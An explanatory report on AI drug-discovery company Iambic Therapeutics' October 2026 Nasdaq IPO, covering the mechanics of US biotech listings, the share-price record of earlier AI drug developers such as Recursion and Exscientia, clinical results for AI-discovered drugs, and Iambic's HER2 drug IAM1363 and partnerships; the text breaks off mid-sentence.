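# How investors received Iambic's October 2026 IPO and other listings by AI drug discovery companies

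## Iambic and the steps of a US biotech IPO

Iambic Therapeutics is a San Diego company that uses artificial intelligence to design drugs, mainly against cancer. On 14 October 2026 it set the terms of its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. It sold 9,375,000 shares at $16 each, raising $150 million at a valuation of about $758 million. Iambic is an AI-first biotech, meaning a drug developer whose main claim to investors is that its own AI models find or design better drugs, or find them faster. The IPO gives some evidence of what stock-market investors will pay for that claim, but the evidence is imperfect because they were also paying for a particular cancer drug, and because the price was also affected by the market for biotech shares that year and the customs and incentives involved in selling an IPO.

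### The company

Tom Miller, now the chief executive, and Fred Manby founded Iambic, originally called Entos. *Iambic, an AI drug discovery specialist, banks $150M in an IPO* (Wu, 2026) dates the launch to 2019, while the company's own press material (Iambic, 2026) gives 2020. The company distinguishes its drugs from its platform, meaning the models, data and automated laboratory it uses to find them.

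Iambic has no approved drug and so no product sales, though partnerships with larger drug companies bring in some revenue. Its most advanced candidate, a pill called IAM1363 for tumours with too much of the growth protein HER2, is in Phase 1, the first stage of testing in people. pharmaphorum's *Iambic files IPO after signing up AbbVie as new partner* (2026) reports that the company hopes to start a registrational trial in 2027, the kind of trial that can support an application for approval.

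Private investors have funded Iambic's work so far, contributing $462 million in total, according to Wu. In October 2023 Iambic Therapeutics (2023) announced a $100 million Series B, a round of share sales to venture funds and similar investors, with the chip maker Nvidia among the new backers. A $50 million extension followed in June 2024. According to Wilson Sonsini (2024), the law firm that advised on the extension, new investors Mubadala Capital and Exor Ventures led it, and earlier investors such as Abingworth, Illumina Ventures and Coatue also took part. In November 2025 Iambic (2025) reported another round of more than $100 million. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund is also a shareholder, as Holloway (2026) notes in *Nvidia-Backed Iambic Therapeutics Files for Nasdaq IPO as 'IAM'*. By the time of the IPO, Iambic already had many owners whose interests differed from those of the people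 about to buy shares.

### Why a company without sales goes public

Drug companies spend heavily on trials years before a drug can earn any money. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a company to test a new drug in three phases of clinical trials.

Phase 1 trials test how much of a drug people can tolerate and what harm it does, often in only a few dozen people. In most fields the participants are healthy volunteers, but in cancer they are usually patients for whom other treatments have stopped working. Doctors in cancer trials also record whether tumours shrink, and companies publicise good results. These results are weak evidence that a drug improves on existing treatment, because there is no comparison group and the dose is still changing.

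In Phase 2, doctors give a chosen dose to a larger group, up to several hundred people with the same disease, to learn whether the drug has the intended effect and what side effects longer use causes. Phase 3, the most expensive phase, compares the drug with the standard treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands of randomly assigned patients, and regulators usually base their decision on it. Cancer drugs sometimes take a shorter path. The FDA can grant early approval based on tumour shrinkage in a mid-sized trial, on condition that the company confirms the benefit later. This is one reason a company still in Phase 1 can talk about a registrational trial the following year.

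A company at Iambic's stage can hardly borrow on this scale, since it has no drug sales to repay a loan with. It can sign partnerships, which usually means giving up part of a drug's future income, or it can sell shares. Iambic had been selling shares privately for years. A stock-market listing opens a much larger pool of buyers and makes it easier to raise money again, because a listed company with good trial results can sell more shares within days at a price everyone can see.

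Nexithon Technologies' *Iambic's $150M IPO Tests the Promise of AI-Designed Cancer Drugs* (2026), an investment firm's summary of the offer documents, reports that about $75 million of the proceeds is for mid-stage trials of IAM1363. Other biotechs also go public to fund trials. According to BioSpace's *IPO Tracker 2026* (2026), Generate:Biomedicines, which also promotes its AI to investors, planned to spend its IPO money on a trial in chronic lung disease, two cancer candidates about to enter Phase 1, and its platform.

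An IPO also gives existing owners a way to sell their shares, although not immediately. Venture funds eventually have to return money to their backers, and employees cannot easily turn their shares into cash. Shares in an unlisted company have no public market, so a holder who wants to sell has to find a buyer privately.

In exchange, the company accepts quarterly reporting, a share price that moves with trial news, and dilution, meaning each existing share represents a smaller fraction of the company once it issues new ones.

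### Filing the prospectus and setting a range

The public part of Iambic's IPO began on 21 September 2026, when the company filed its S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The S-1 is the first version of the prospectus, the document that sets out the offer, the business and its risks. SEC staff check whether the disclosure is complete and ask for changes. They do not judge whether the shares are worth buying, and prospectuses carry a notice on the cover explaining this.

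US rules also let a company submit a draft confidentially, as long as it makes the draft public at least 15 days before it starts presenting to investors. Iambic probably did this, because it priced its shares 23 days after its public filing, which is a short time for a first review.

The S-1 listed J.P. Morgan, Jefferies, BofA Securities and Citigroup as the lead underwriters, the banks that market the shares, buy them from the company and resell them to investors. All four were also bookrunners, the underwriters that collect the orders. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Iambic Therapeutics (IAM) files S-1 to bring AI drug discovery public* (2026) took this line-up as a signal of institutional demand. That seems too strong, because the banks had signed on before investors had placed any orders. Their involvement is still some evidence of demand, since large banks do turn down companies that they doubt they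 can sell.

Iambic's first filing did not include a price or deal size. Some companies do include an amount at this stage, but it tends to mean little. When the cancer biotech Eikon Therapeutics filed in January 2026 to raise up to $100 million, Renaissance Capital treated the sum as a likely placeholder in *Immuno-responsive cancer biotech Eikon Therapeutics files for an estimated $300 million IPO* (2026). Eikon later raised $381 million, according to BioSpace.

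On 8 October, Iambic filed an amended prospectus offering the 9,375,000 shares at $15 to $17 each (24/7 Wall St., *Iambic Therapeutics sets $15 to $17 range*, 2026). This price range, within which the banks market the shares, had a midpoint of $16. Iambic would have raised $140.6 million at the bottom of the range and $159.4 million at the top. A company and its banks choose the range mostly by comparing the business with similar listed companies and sounding out a few large investors beforehand. The range is not binding, so if demand is stronger or weaker than expected, they can move it, price the shares outside it, or change the number of shares.

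### The roadshow, the orders and the price

After the price range is filed, managers go on a roadshow, a series of meetings, usually over several days, in which they present the company to possible buyers. Iambic had only five trading days for this, from Thursday 8 October to the pricing on Wednesday 14 October, inclusive. Miller later discussed the experience with Bell (2026) in *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public*.

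During the roadshow, the bookrunners collect orders from fund managers in a "book", a process called bookbuilding. Fund managers say how many shares they want, either at any price within the range or only up to a limit. The orders do not commit the funds until the price is final. A few investors may disclose their interest earlier through an indication of interest, a non-binding statement in the prospectus that a named investor may buy a stated amount at the offer price. Iambic had such statements from ARK Investment Management and Duquesne Family Office, for up to $60 million of shares.

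The company and the lead banks then agree on the price, normally after the stock market closes. The parties involved have different interests in what that price is.

- **The company** gains from a high price. Each extra dollar per share would have brought Iambic $9.4 million before fees. But it will probably need to sell shares again within a few years, and investors who lost money the first time make poor customers for the second sale.
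- **Existing shareholders** also favour a high price, because the company then gives away less of itself for the same cash. Those who intend to buy more shares in the IPO have mixed feelings about this.
- **New buyers** want a low price and a large allocation. They have every reason to say less than they would be willing to pay.
- **The underwriters** sit between the two sides. Their fee rises with the price, but slowly, and the funds on the other side of the table are clients who come back for the next IPO and the one after that.

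The underwriting fee gives banks only a weak incentive to push for the highest possible price. A prospectus on the investor site of Enliven Therapeutics (2020), for a biotech IPO that also priced at $16, lists an underwriting discount of $1.12 a share, or 7%. The banks therefore paid the company $14.88 for each share and resold it at $16. At the same rate, Iambic's underwriters would have earned $10.5 million, and a price one dollar higher would have added only about $656,000.

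The banks also carry a risk, because once they sign the underwriting agreement on the evening of pricing, they have to buy the whole issue even if their customers don't follow through. This gives them a reason to prefer a price that leaves plenty of orders unfilled, which the company doesn't share.

The banks also decide, in consultation with the company, how many shares each investor gets. When orders exceed the shares on offer, most funds receive fewer than they asked for. Companies generally prefer funds that plan to hold the shares for years over traders who plan to sell on the first morning, though nobody can enforce those plans.

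### First trade and closing

Iambic's shares began trading the next day, Thursday 15 October, on Nasdaq under the symbol IAM. Nasdaq collects buy and sell orders in the morning and opens trading at the price that matches the most shares, which can differ from the offer price. From then on investors buy from each other, and none of the money goes to the company. The first day is usually measured by the first-day return, the percentage change from the offer price to the closing price. A large positive return pleases the funds that received shares in the IPO, but it also means that the company could probably have sold its shares at a higher price.

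The sale was still incomplete at that point. At the closing, the company delivers the shares to the underwriters and receives its money. Iambic said it expected to close on Friday 16 October, two days after pricing, according to *英伟达支持的AI制药公司Iambic IPO定价16美元 预计募资1.5亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance portal 金融界. The gap is routine, and only unusual events, such as a serious breach of the underwriting agreement, stop a sale between pricing and closing.

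### The over-allotment option

According to 金融界, the same announcement included an over-allotment option, which gave the underwriters 30 days to buy up to 1,406,250 additional shares from Iambic at the offer price. That is 15% of the original offering, the most that US rules allow, and would raise $22.5 million before fees at $16 a share. Bankers call this kind of option a greenshoe, after the Green Shoe Manufacturing Company, an early user.

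The option lets the banks sell more shares and also gives them a way to support the price. In a typical IPO, they sell investors 115% of the shares the company has initially agreed to supply. For Iambic, that would be 10,781,250 shares, of which the company had so far agreed to supply 9,375,000. The banks would owe investors the other 1,406,250, which they can get in two ways.

If the share price rises to $20, buying the missing shares on the market would cost the banks $4 more per share than they received. So they exercise the option and buy new shares from the company, which collects the extra money. If the price falls to $14, the banks let the option lapse and buy the shares on the market for $19.7 million, compared with the $22.5 million their customers paid. The banks generally keep the difference, and the company gets nothing extra. These purchases add demand when the price is weak,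 which slows the fall.

The use of an option therefore gives some indication of how a share has traded. Full exercise usually means that the price stayed above the offer price, while partial exercise suggests that the banks bought some shares on the market. Underwriters can decide quickly, and the chip company Ambiq announced on the day its IPO closed in July 2025 that its underwriters had taken all 600,000 of their optional shares (Ambiq, 2025). Iambic's underwriters had until about 13 November to decide.

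### The lock-up

Most of a newly listed company's shares cannot be sold at first. Before an IPO, the underwriters ask directors, employees and nearly all earlier investors to agree to a lock-up, which is a promise not to sell their shares for a set period, usually 180 days. New buyers want this protection. Iambic was valued at $758 million at $16 a share, which implies roughly 47 million shares, of which the IPO accounted for only about a fifth. If venture funds that had bought years earlier at lower prices had all sold in the first week, they would have offered far more shares than investors wanted to buy.

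The lock-up is a private contract that no law requires. The underwriters can release a shareholder early, and some agreements end sooner if the share price reaches a set level or the company has published its results. During the lock-up, the float (the shares that can be freely traded) consists mostly of shares from the IPO. When the float is small, even a modest order can move the price, which matters when interpreting a biotech's first months of trading.

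A lock-up of the usual length, counted from the day of pricing, would let Iambic's earlier shareholders sell from about 12 April 2027. The end date of a lock-up is public, so investors can prepare for it. Share prices often fall slightly around that time as more shares become available for sale.

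## How earlier AI drug companies fared on the stock market

Several companies that use computers to find drugs went public between 2020 and 2022, and most investors who bought their shares lost money. In the week of Iambic's October 2026 IPO, Bell wrote that investors were enthusiastic about AI in general but less so about drug companies built around it.

The table covers seven of the best-known listings. The sums raised leave out over-allotment shares, and the early highs are approximate.

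| Company | Listed | Offer price | Raised | Early high | Price at end of 2024, or fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrödinger | February 2020 | $17 | $202 million | $110 (February 2021) | $19.29 (up 13%) |
| Relay Therapeutics | July 2020 | $20 | $400 million | $60 (winter 2020–21) | $4.12 (down 79%) |
| AbCellera | December 2020 | $20 | $483 million | $59 (first day) | $2.93 (down 85%) |
| Recursion | April 2021 | $18 | $436 million | $40 (July 2021) | $6.76 (down 62%); just under $4 in October 2026 |
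| Absci | July 2021 | $16 | $200 million | $30 (summer 2021) | $2.62 (down 84%) |
| Exscientia | October 2021 | $22 | $305 million, plus $160 million placed privately | High $20s (October 2021) | Bought by Recursion in November 2024 for shares worth $4.67 (down 79%) |
| BenevolentAI | April 2022 (Amsterdam) | €10 | €225 million | €10 (April 2022) | Left the exchange in March 2025, down more than 90% |

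BenevolentAI went public by merging with a listed shell company that had raised cash to buy a business, rather than through an ordinary IPO. The shell's investors had paid €10 per share.

Many investors lost more than a comparison with the offer price shows, because only those who received shares in the IPO paid that price. AbCellera closed its first day at almost three times its offer price, and someone who bought at that price had lost about 95% by the end of 2024.

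Schrödinger, the only one of the seven above its offer price on that date, is also the least typical. Its sales of simulation software to other drug companies brought in about $180 million in 2024, so its shares depend less on its own drugs. AbCellera also fits the group loosely. It finds antibodies for partners, and its early share price depended heavily on a COVID-19 treatment it had discovered with Eli Lilly.

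### Exscientia

Exscientia, based in Oxford, used software to propose and rank molecules, which its chemists then made and tested in short cycles. Its best-known drug candidate, DSP-1181 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, entered trials in January 2020. The press widely described it as the first AI-designed drug given to people.

When Exscientia listed in October 2021, its evidence was mostly about speed. CAS, the American Chemical Society's chemical information service, examined how new the company's first three clinical molecules were. All three were still in Phase 1, and Exscientia had not published their exact structures, so CAS worked from patent filings and the IPO prospectus. Investors also had little means of judging how original the chemistry was, and they had no proof that the drugs worked in patients.

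Work on DSP-1181 ended in January 2022, three months after the IPO, according to IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes the molecule as having looked safe in Phase 1 and cites the case as a reminder that fast discovery doesn't guarantee progress in the clinic. Exscientia later stopped work on a cancer drug that blocks the A2A receptor because a competitor's data suggested that the approach had limited effect, according to another review, *AI in Drug Discovery*.

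By 7 August 2024 Exscientia's shares were at $4.50. The next day the company agreed to sell itself to Recursion, a larger American rival whose shares had also fallen a long way. Recursion offered 0.7729 of its own shares for each Exscientia share, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Recursion and Exscientia merge to form drug discovery company*. At Recursion's price of $6.37 the day before, that was worth $4.92, a premium of only 9%. Exscientia's shares rose 17% to $5.27 on the news and Recursion's rose 4%, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet.

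Exscientia's shares later fell below their $22 IPO price. When its merger with Recursion closed on 20 November 2024, Recursion's share price was $6.04, according to a Recursion filing, which made each Exscientia share worth $4.67. An investor who bought at the IPO and held the Recursion shares from the merger until October 2026 would have had about $3 left of each $22 invested.

### Recursion

Recursion, in Salt Lake City, photographs huge numbers of human cells after switching off genes or adding chemicals. It trains models on the images to find chemicals that make diseased cells look healthy again. Much of its early pipeline consisted of existing compounds for which this method had suggested a new use, including REC-994 for a disease that causes malformed blood vessels in the brain.

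The shares more than doubled within about three months of the April 2021 listing, then fell for most of the next three years. They rallied to $15.74 in early 2024 but were back down to $6.32 by August, according to the business blogger Sramana Mitra. That June, Mani Foroohar, an analyst at the investment bank Leerink Partners, had called the stock "a 'show-me' story" and cut his price target to $9, partly because of past delays in trials, in a note that GEN quoted in its report on the merger. Endpoints News' *Endpoints 11 winner Iambic Therapeutics*, a profile of the company, also used the phrase in its headline.

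Recursion (2024) promised that the merged company would report about ten trial readouts over the following 18 months. The two companies had $850 million in cash between them and expected to save $100 million a year by combining. But REC-994 showed little benefit, and in May 2025 Recursion dropped it along with two other clinical programmes. Recursion's shares stood at $3.34 on 25 June 2026, according to FinancialContent's *Recursion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026). When Iambic listed, they were just under $4, 78% below their offer price.

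Recursion could still raise money. In October 2026 it raised another $200 million and said its cash would last into 2029, according to The Biotech Times' *Recursion raises $200m, reports FAP and cancer trial updates* (2026). A month later, too late to influence Iambic's IPO buyers, the company agreed with the FDA on the design of a Phase 3 trial of REC-4881, a pill for an inherited disease that fills the bowel with polyps. The trial should start in the second half of 2027, according to Griffith (2026), in *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug*. That would be more than six years after Recursion's own IPO, and the company had licensed the molecule from the Japanese drug company Takeda.

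### Why the shares fell

Biotech shares in general fell steeply after early 2021. The SPDR S&P Biotech ETF, a common yardstick, is a fund that holds US biotech shares in roughly equal amounts. It dropped from about $174 in February 2021 to about $65 in May 2022. Interest rates were rising, which lowers the value of companies whose profits lie far in the future. Investors who want a return of 10% a year will pay $39 today for $100 in ten years, but only $29 if they want 13%.

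The sector's fall explains only a modest part of Exscientia's, because the fund later recovered much of its loss. Between Exscientia's IPO and the merger announcement in August 2024, the fund fell from about $125 to about $97. If Exscientia's shares had fallen by the same percentage, they would have been worth about $17 instead of $4.50. Recursion did even worse relative to the fund. By the end of 2025 the fund was back at about $120, close to its level when Recursion listed, while Recursion traded at about $4.

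The fund is a hard benchmark to match, though, because it includes established companies with drugs on sale. Most of the young, unprofitable biotechs that went public in 2021 did much worse than the fund, whether or not they talked about AI. Part of the gap therefore arose because investors bought early-stage biotech near the top of the market.

Failed drugs account for another part. In the clearest case, BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 missed its efficacy goals in April 2023, and the company then laid off 180 people, according to IntuitionLabs. MedCity News (2023) reported that AI-discovered molecules also disappointed in schizophrenia and cancer that year. Schrödinger halted a cancer drug, SGR-2921, in August 2025 after two deaths that investigators linked to the treatment. Such failures are common in the industry, where more than 90% of drugs that enter trials never reach the market.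 They hurt these companies more because the companies had few other drugs in trials and had persuaded investors that software would improve the odds.

Cash use also matters, because it leads to dilution. Recursion's net losses from 2021 to 2024 totaled about $1.2 billion, far more than its IPO raised, so it kept issuing shares. It issued more to buy Exscientia, whose owners received 26% of the combined company. Recursion was worth about $3 billion at its IPO price and still roughly $2 billion in October 2026, but by then it had about three times as many shares.

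It is harder to say how much of the loss comes from the AI label itself. BioSpace noted that both Recursion and Exscientia raised hundreds of millions in 2021 on the strength of their technology, and Mitra blames the later decline on scepticism about what AI can do for drug discovery. Both are probably partly right. But measuring the effect would require comparing AI companies with other biotechs that listed in the same months with drugs at the same stage, and seven companies are too few for that. The early highs do suggest that investors paid something for the label. Recursion reached a value of more than $6 billion in July 2021 without having shown that any of its drugs worked.

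### AI-discovered drugs in trials

Clinical trials are a more direct test of these companies' claims. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the first broad attempt to tally the results in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotechs and found 75 drugs and vaccines that had entered trials since 2015, though few had finished. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 with Phase 1 results had succeeded, as had 4 of the 10 with Phase 2 results.

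The Phase 1 success rate of almost 90% is well above the industry's historical range of 40% to 65%. The Phase 2 rate of 40% is about average, but it is based on only ten drugs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%, so AI drugs could be much better or much worse than others at this stage.

If the pattern is real, it may be because Phase 1 results depend mostly on the molecule, while Phase 2 results also depend on whether the protein it acts on matters in the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has become good at making well-behaved molecules but does not yet reduce the biological risk. Bender and colleagues doubt even the Phase 1 advantage. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises their argument that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are already less likely.

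The count also depends on the definition of an AI-discovered drug. Jayatunga and colleagues included old drugs for which AI had found new uses and ordinary molecules aimed at targets AI had picked. As Professor Deane notes in an article reposted by Human Progress, there is no agreed definition, and humans had done much of the work in every case up to then.

More drugs have reached patients since. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites an analysis from that year's main American cancer conference that counted 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies; 60 of the drugs had completed Phase 1. There have also been new failures, including Verge Genomics' AI-discovered drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, 2026). Two other drugs have done better, and investors in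 2026 could cite both in the field's favor.

Rentosertib is a pill from Insilico Medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. AI played a larger role in its discovery than in that of almost any other drug in trials. Insilico used its software to identify the target, a protein called TNIK, and its generative models to design the molecule. The company says it took about 18 months and $150,000 to get from the start of the project to a candidate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises treating these figures with caution because they are self-reported.

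*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients on the drug had an adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo, and liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6) in the 17 on placebo.

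The 98.4 ml is the change within one group, though some later reviews present it as an improvement over placebo. The difference between that group and the placebo group is about 119 ml, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a margin of error of about 125 ml. The result is encouraging for a disease in which lung function normally declines, but chance could still explain it, especially as this was the best of the three doses tested.

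A larger trial should settle the matter. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, the company plans to follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, again with a placebo group. Respiratory Therapy reports that the main measure is the yearly rate of decline in forced vital capacity. Investors in Iambic's IPO therefore had to decide whether to buy at least a year before the trial produced any result.

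**Zasocitinib**, a psoriasis pill, has much stronger evidence. Takeda ran two Phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 adults in 21 countries, according to ChemXplore's *Takeda’s Zasocitinib*. After 16 weeks, 71.4% and 69.2% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin. Pharmacally's *Takeda’s Oral TYK2 Inhibitor Zasocitinib Delivers Strong Phase 3 Results* reports figures of 11% to 13% on placebo and about 30% on apremilast, an older pill. Side effects occurred in 62.1% of patients on zasocitinib and 46.9% on placebo. More than 90% of the patients who responded kept the benefit through week 60, and in July 2026 Takeda was still preparing to submit the data to the FDA, according to AJMC (2026).

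AI deserves less credit for this drug, which Nimbus Therapeutics designed with Schrödinger's software. The software relies heavily on physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, and human chemists chose which molecules to make. The drug's target, a protein called TYK2, was already well known, and Bristol Myers Squibb has sold a pill against it since 2022. Computation probably helped Nimbus make a better molecule for a proven target, which is valuable in itself. Takeda paid $4 billion upfront for the programme in 2023, according to Timmerman Report's *The Best AI Health Innovators Have a Feel for People* (2026). Schrödinger, a shareholder in Nimbus, received well over $100 million of that.

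### Whether newer companies should do better

A sceptic can read all this as evidence that AI improves the design of molecules, which costs little compared with testing them. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of $670.8 million, including the cost of failed programmes and capital, and 10.8 years to take a cancer drug through all three phases of trials. Even free and instant discovery would barely reduce that cost unless more of the drugs worked. David Shaywitz argues in the Timmerman Report article that the knowledge needed to pick drugs that work is scarce, because researchers have plenty of laboratory data but much less from patients. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico puts its average time to a candidate molecule at 13 months but concedes that such gains don't matter if the drugs fail in trials.

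Defenders of the newer companies answer that this record reflects old technology. The 75 drugs in the 2024 study had all entered trials by the end of 2023, so their designers mostly used the methods of the 2010s. Recursion went public three months before Google DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2, the model that made accurate predictions of protein shapes widely available. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a review favorable to the newer methods, presents rentosertib as early clinical support for them. Private investors seem to agree that the technology has moved on. Dogum reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, raised $5 billion in 2026, but doubts that AI will cure most diseases within ten years.

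The models have certainly improved, but investors can't easily check whether the drugs have too. Trials take so long that the available results always come from older software. A company can therefore argue at any time that its results don't reflect its current models, as Exscientia could have in 2021.

The other half of the defence, that later companies go public with more advanced drugs, fits some of them better than Iambic. IAM1363 was still in Phase 1, as Exscientia's drugs had been, although Iambic could show early results in cancer patients. IAM1363 also resembles zasocitinib more than rentosertib because it acts on a known target, HER2, which doctors have used drugs against since 1998. A known target lowers the risk that the biology is wrong, but the new molecule has to beat drugs that already work.

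## What Iambic offered investors in drugs, partnerships and AI software

Iambic told investors it had earmarked $125 million, most of the IPO proceeds, and more than half of that was for IAM1363, according to pharmaphorum's *Iambic prices its IPO, seeking to raise up to $160m* (2026).

| Use of the money | What it acts on or does | Stage in October 2026 | Planned spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM1363 | HER2 | Phase 1 | $75 million |
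| IAM217 | KIF18A | Application to start trials just filed | $15 million |
| IAM-C1 | CDK2 and CDK4 | Laboratory and animal tests | $15 million |
| AI platform | Predicts how molecules will behave | In use | $20 million |

Iambic calls its platform "molecular superintelligence", but 84% of the money it earmarked was for three drugs. Software could still make up more than 16% of the company's value, since trials cost far more than computing. Even so, people who bought the shares for the AI were mostly paying for fairly ordinary cancer research.

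### IAM1363

HER2 is a protein on the surface of cells that passes on signals to grow. Tumour cells carry too much of it in roughly one in six breast cancers, and a mutation keeps it switched on in a few per cent of lung cancers. IAM1363 is a tyrosine kinase inhibitor, a small molecule that enters the cell and blocks the part of the protein that sends the signal.

Several drugs already do this, so Iambic's case depends on IAM1363 doing it better. Older pills also block EGFR, a close relative of HER2 that healthy skin and gut cells need. About 40% of patients had severe diarrhoea in the main trial of one such pill, neratinib, in early breast cancer. IAM1363 interacts very little with EGFR, according to pharmaphorum. It binds to HER2 when the protein is in an inactive shape, and BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'IAM-1363'* describes it as the first reported HER2 inhibitor of this type. Related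 proteins often differ more in their inactive shapes than in their active ones, so chemists have a better chance of targeting only one of them.

Iambic also designed the drug to enter the brain. Up to half of patients with advanced HER2-positive breast cancer eventually develop tumours there, and the blood-brain barrier keeps many drugs out.

The first patient took IAM1363 in March 2024, according to The Pharma Letter's *Iambic Therapeutics*. The National Cancer Institute's *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in HER2 Cancers* describes a trial with four parts. In the first, doctors raised the dose from one group of patients to the next. Iambic (2025) announced in June 2025 that it had finished this part and was taking two doses into the second, which compares them for safety and early signs of benefit. The later parts give the drug to more patients, alone or with other cancer treatments. Everyone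 knows what they are taking, and there is no comparison group.

The IAM1363 trial is large for Phase 1. Veeva's *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in HER2 Cancers*, which reproduces the US trial registry, lists 383 planned participants at 48 sites. The British Health Research Authority's *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in Participants with Advanced Cancers* gives about 243. The figures probably differ because the two registries hold different versions of the plan. Even with the lower number, the later parts of the trial will provide much of the evidence that a Phase 2 trial would, so Iambic's hope of starting a registrational trial in 2027 is more plausible than the "Phase 1" label suggests.

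Iambic presented its first results at a European cancer congress in October 2025. Among 18 patients who took at least 960 mg, 28% had a partial response, which normally means that the tumours' combined diameter shrank by at least 30% (Iambic, 2025). The rate was 33% in patients with measurable brain tumours, Sneha S K reported for Reuters.

The 28% is five patients. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 51%, so the drug might work in as few as one patient in eight or as many as one in two. The figure leaves out patients who received doses below 960 mg. That is reasonable if those doses were too low to work, but it could make the drug look better than it is if Iambic chose the cut-off after seeing the results. The brain result excludes some of the most urgent cases, because the trial did not admit patients whose brain tumours needed immediate surgery or radiation.

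Even so, five responses are good evidence that the drug can shrink tumours. Advanced tumours rarely shrink by that much on their own, and these patients had already had several treatments. Some responders had previously taken Enhertu or tucatinib, two of the drugs IAM1363 would compete with. It is much harder to tell from such a small group how long the responses last or whether patients live longer.

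Iambic calls the safety profile favourable. If the drug spares EGFR, patients should have less diarrhoea and rash than on the older pills, and the difference should be large enough for doctors to notice fairly early. Rarer harms are harder to detect, because a trial of 50 patients has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in 50.

Competition is strong and differs by cancer. In breast cancer, the main rivals are Enhertu, an antibody from Daiichi Sankyo and AstraZeneca that carries chemotherapy to the tumour, and Pfizer's tucatinib, a pill that also spares EGFR and enters the brain. In tucatinib's main trial, 47% of patients with active, measurable brain tumours had them shrink substantially, though these patients were also taking an antibody and chemotherapy.

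Boehringer Ingelheim's zongertinib won US approval for lung cancer in August 2025 after tumours shrank in 75% of 71 patients. Those patients had lung cancers with HER2 mutations and had not yet tried other HER2 drugs of the main modern types. Among 34 patients who had already taken an antibody like Enhertu, the rate was 44%. Iambic's 28% came from 18 patients who had a mixture of cancers and had mostly run out of options, so the two drugs may be closer than these rates suggest. Iambic says that IAM1363 was more active than zongertinib in laboratory models of lung cancer, but such comparisons predict results in patients poorly, and companies usually publish them when their own drug does better. Bayer, one of Iambic's partners, has a third pill for the same lung cancers, sevabertinib.

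IAM1363's best opportunity is probably in breast cancer that has spread to the brain or come back after Enhertu, where patients have fewer good treatment options. This market is smaller than the one for HER2-positive cancer as a whole. Iambic could also develop the drug for earlier treatment, but would then have to run larger trials against drugs that work well.

Even if IAM1363 succeeds, shareholders may have to share the income with a partner. Iambic offered the drug for licensing in its entry for a trade convention in June 2026, three months before the public filing, according to BIO's *Iambic* (2026). A licence would also bring in a partner with money for large trials.

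### IAM217 and IAM-C1

IAM217 blocks KIF18A, a protein that helps line up chromosomes when a cell divides. Healthy cells can usually manage without it, while some cancer cells with badly disordered chromosomes can't. Iambic is developing the drug for breast and ovarian cancer. According to Nexithon Technologies, it applied on 5 October, nine days before it priced the IPO, to begin testing the drug in people. The FDA has 30 days to object to such an application, so investors had to place their orders before they knew the outcome. At least one other company, Volastra Therapeutics, already had KIF18A drugs in trials.

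IAM-C1 is an attempt to improve on a successful class of breast cancer pills. Palbociclib and similar drugs block CDK4 and CDK6, two enzymes that push cells to divide. Blocking CDK6 tends to lower the number of white blood cells, and tumours can survive treatment by relying on a third enzyme, CDK2. Iambic's molecule blocks CDK2 and CDK4 and is supposed to leave related enzymes such as CDK6 alone. In September, Iambic expected to apply by the end of the year to start trials.

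Neither drug had results in patients, so both were worth much less than IAM1363 by the usual valuation methods. They still matter to the argument about the platform, because investors would have more reason to believe in the software if it produced three good drugs. A single one could be the result of luck or the work of a few talented chemists.

### The partnerships

By October 2026, Iambic listed six partners: AbbVie, Takeda, Lundbeck, Revolution Medicines, Jazz and Bayer. The agreements differ considerably, and only some could bring in large sums.

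In a typical discovery deal, the larger company pays the smaller one when it signs, and often pays for research along the way. It promises further payments, called milestones, if a drug reaches agreed points, such as the start of a trial, approval or a certain level of sales. It may also promise royalties, a percentage of sales. The smaller company can count only on the signing payment.

AbbVie's deal follows this pattern. It covers small-molecule drugs in immunology, neuroscience and oncology, and includes an upfront payment, milestones and royalties that rise with sales. The companies did not disclose the amounts, so investors could not tell from the announcement how much AbbVie had risked. Iambic announced the deal at almost the same time as its public IPO filing and the newest version of its software. A partner of AbbVie's size is good publicity for an IPO, so Iambic had a strong incentive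 to sign the deal by then.

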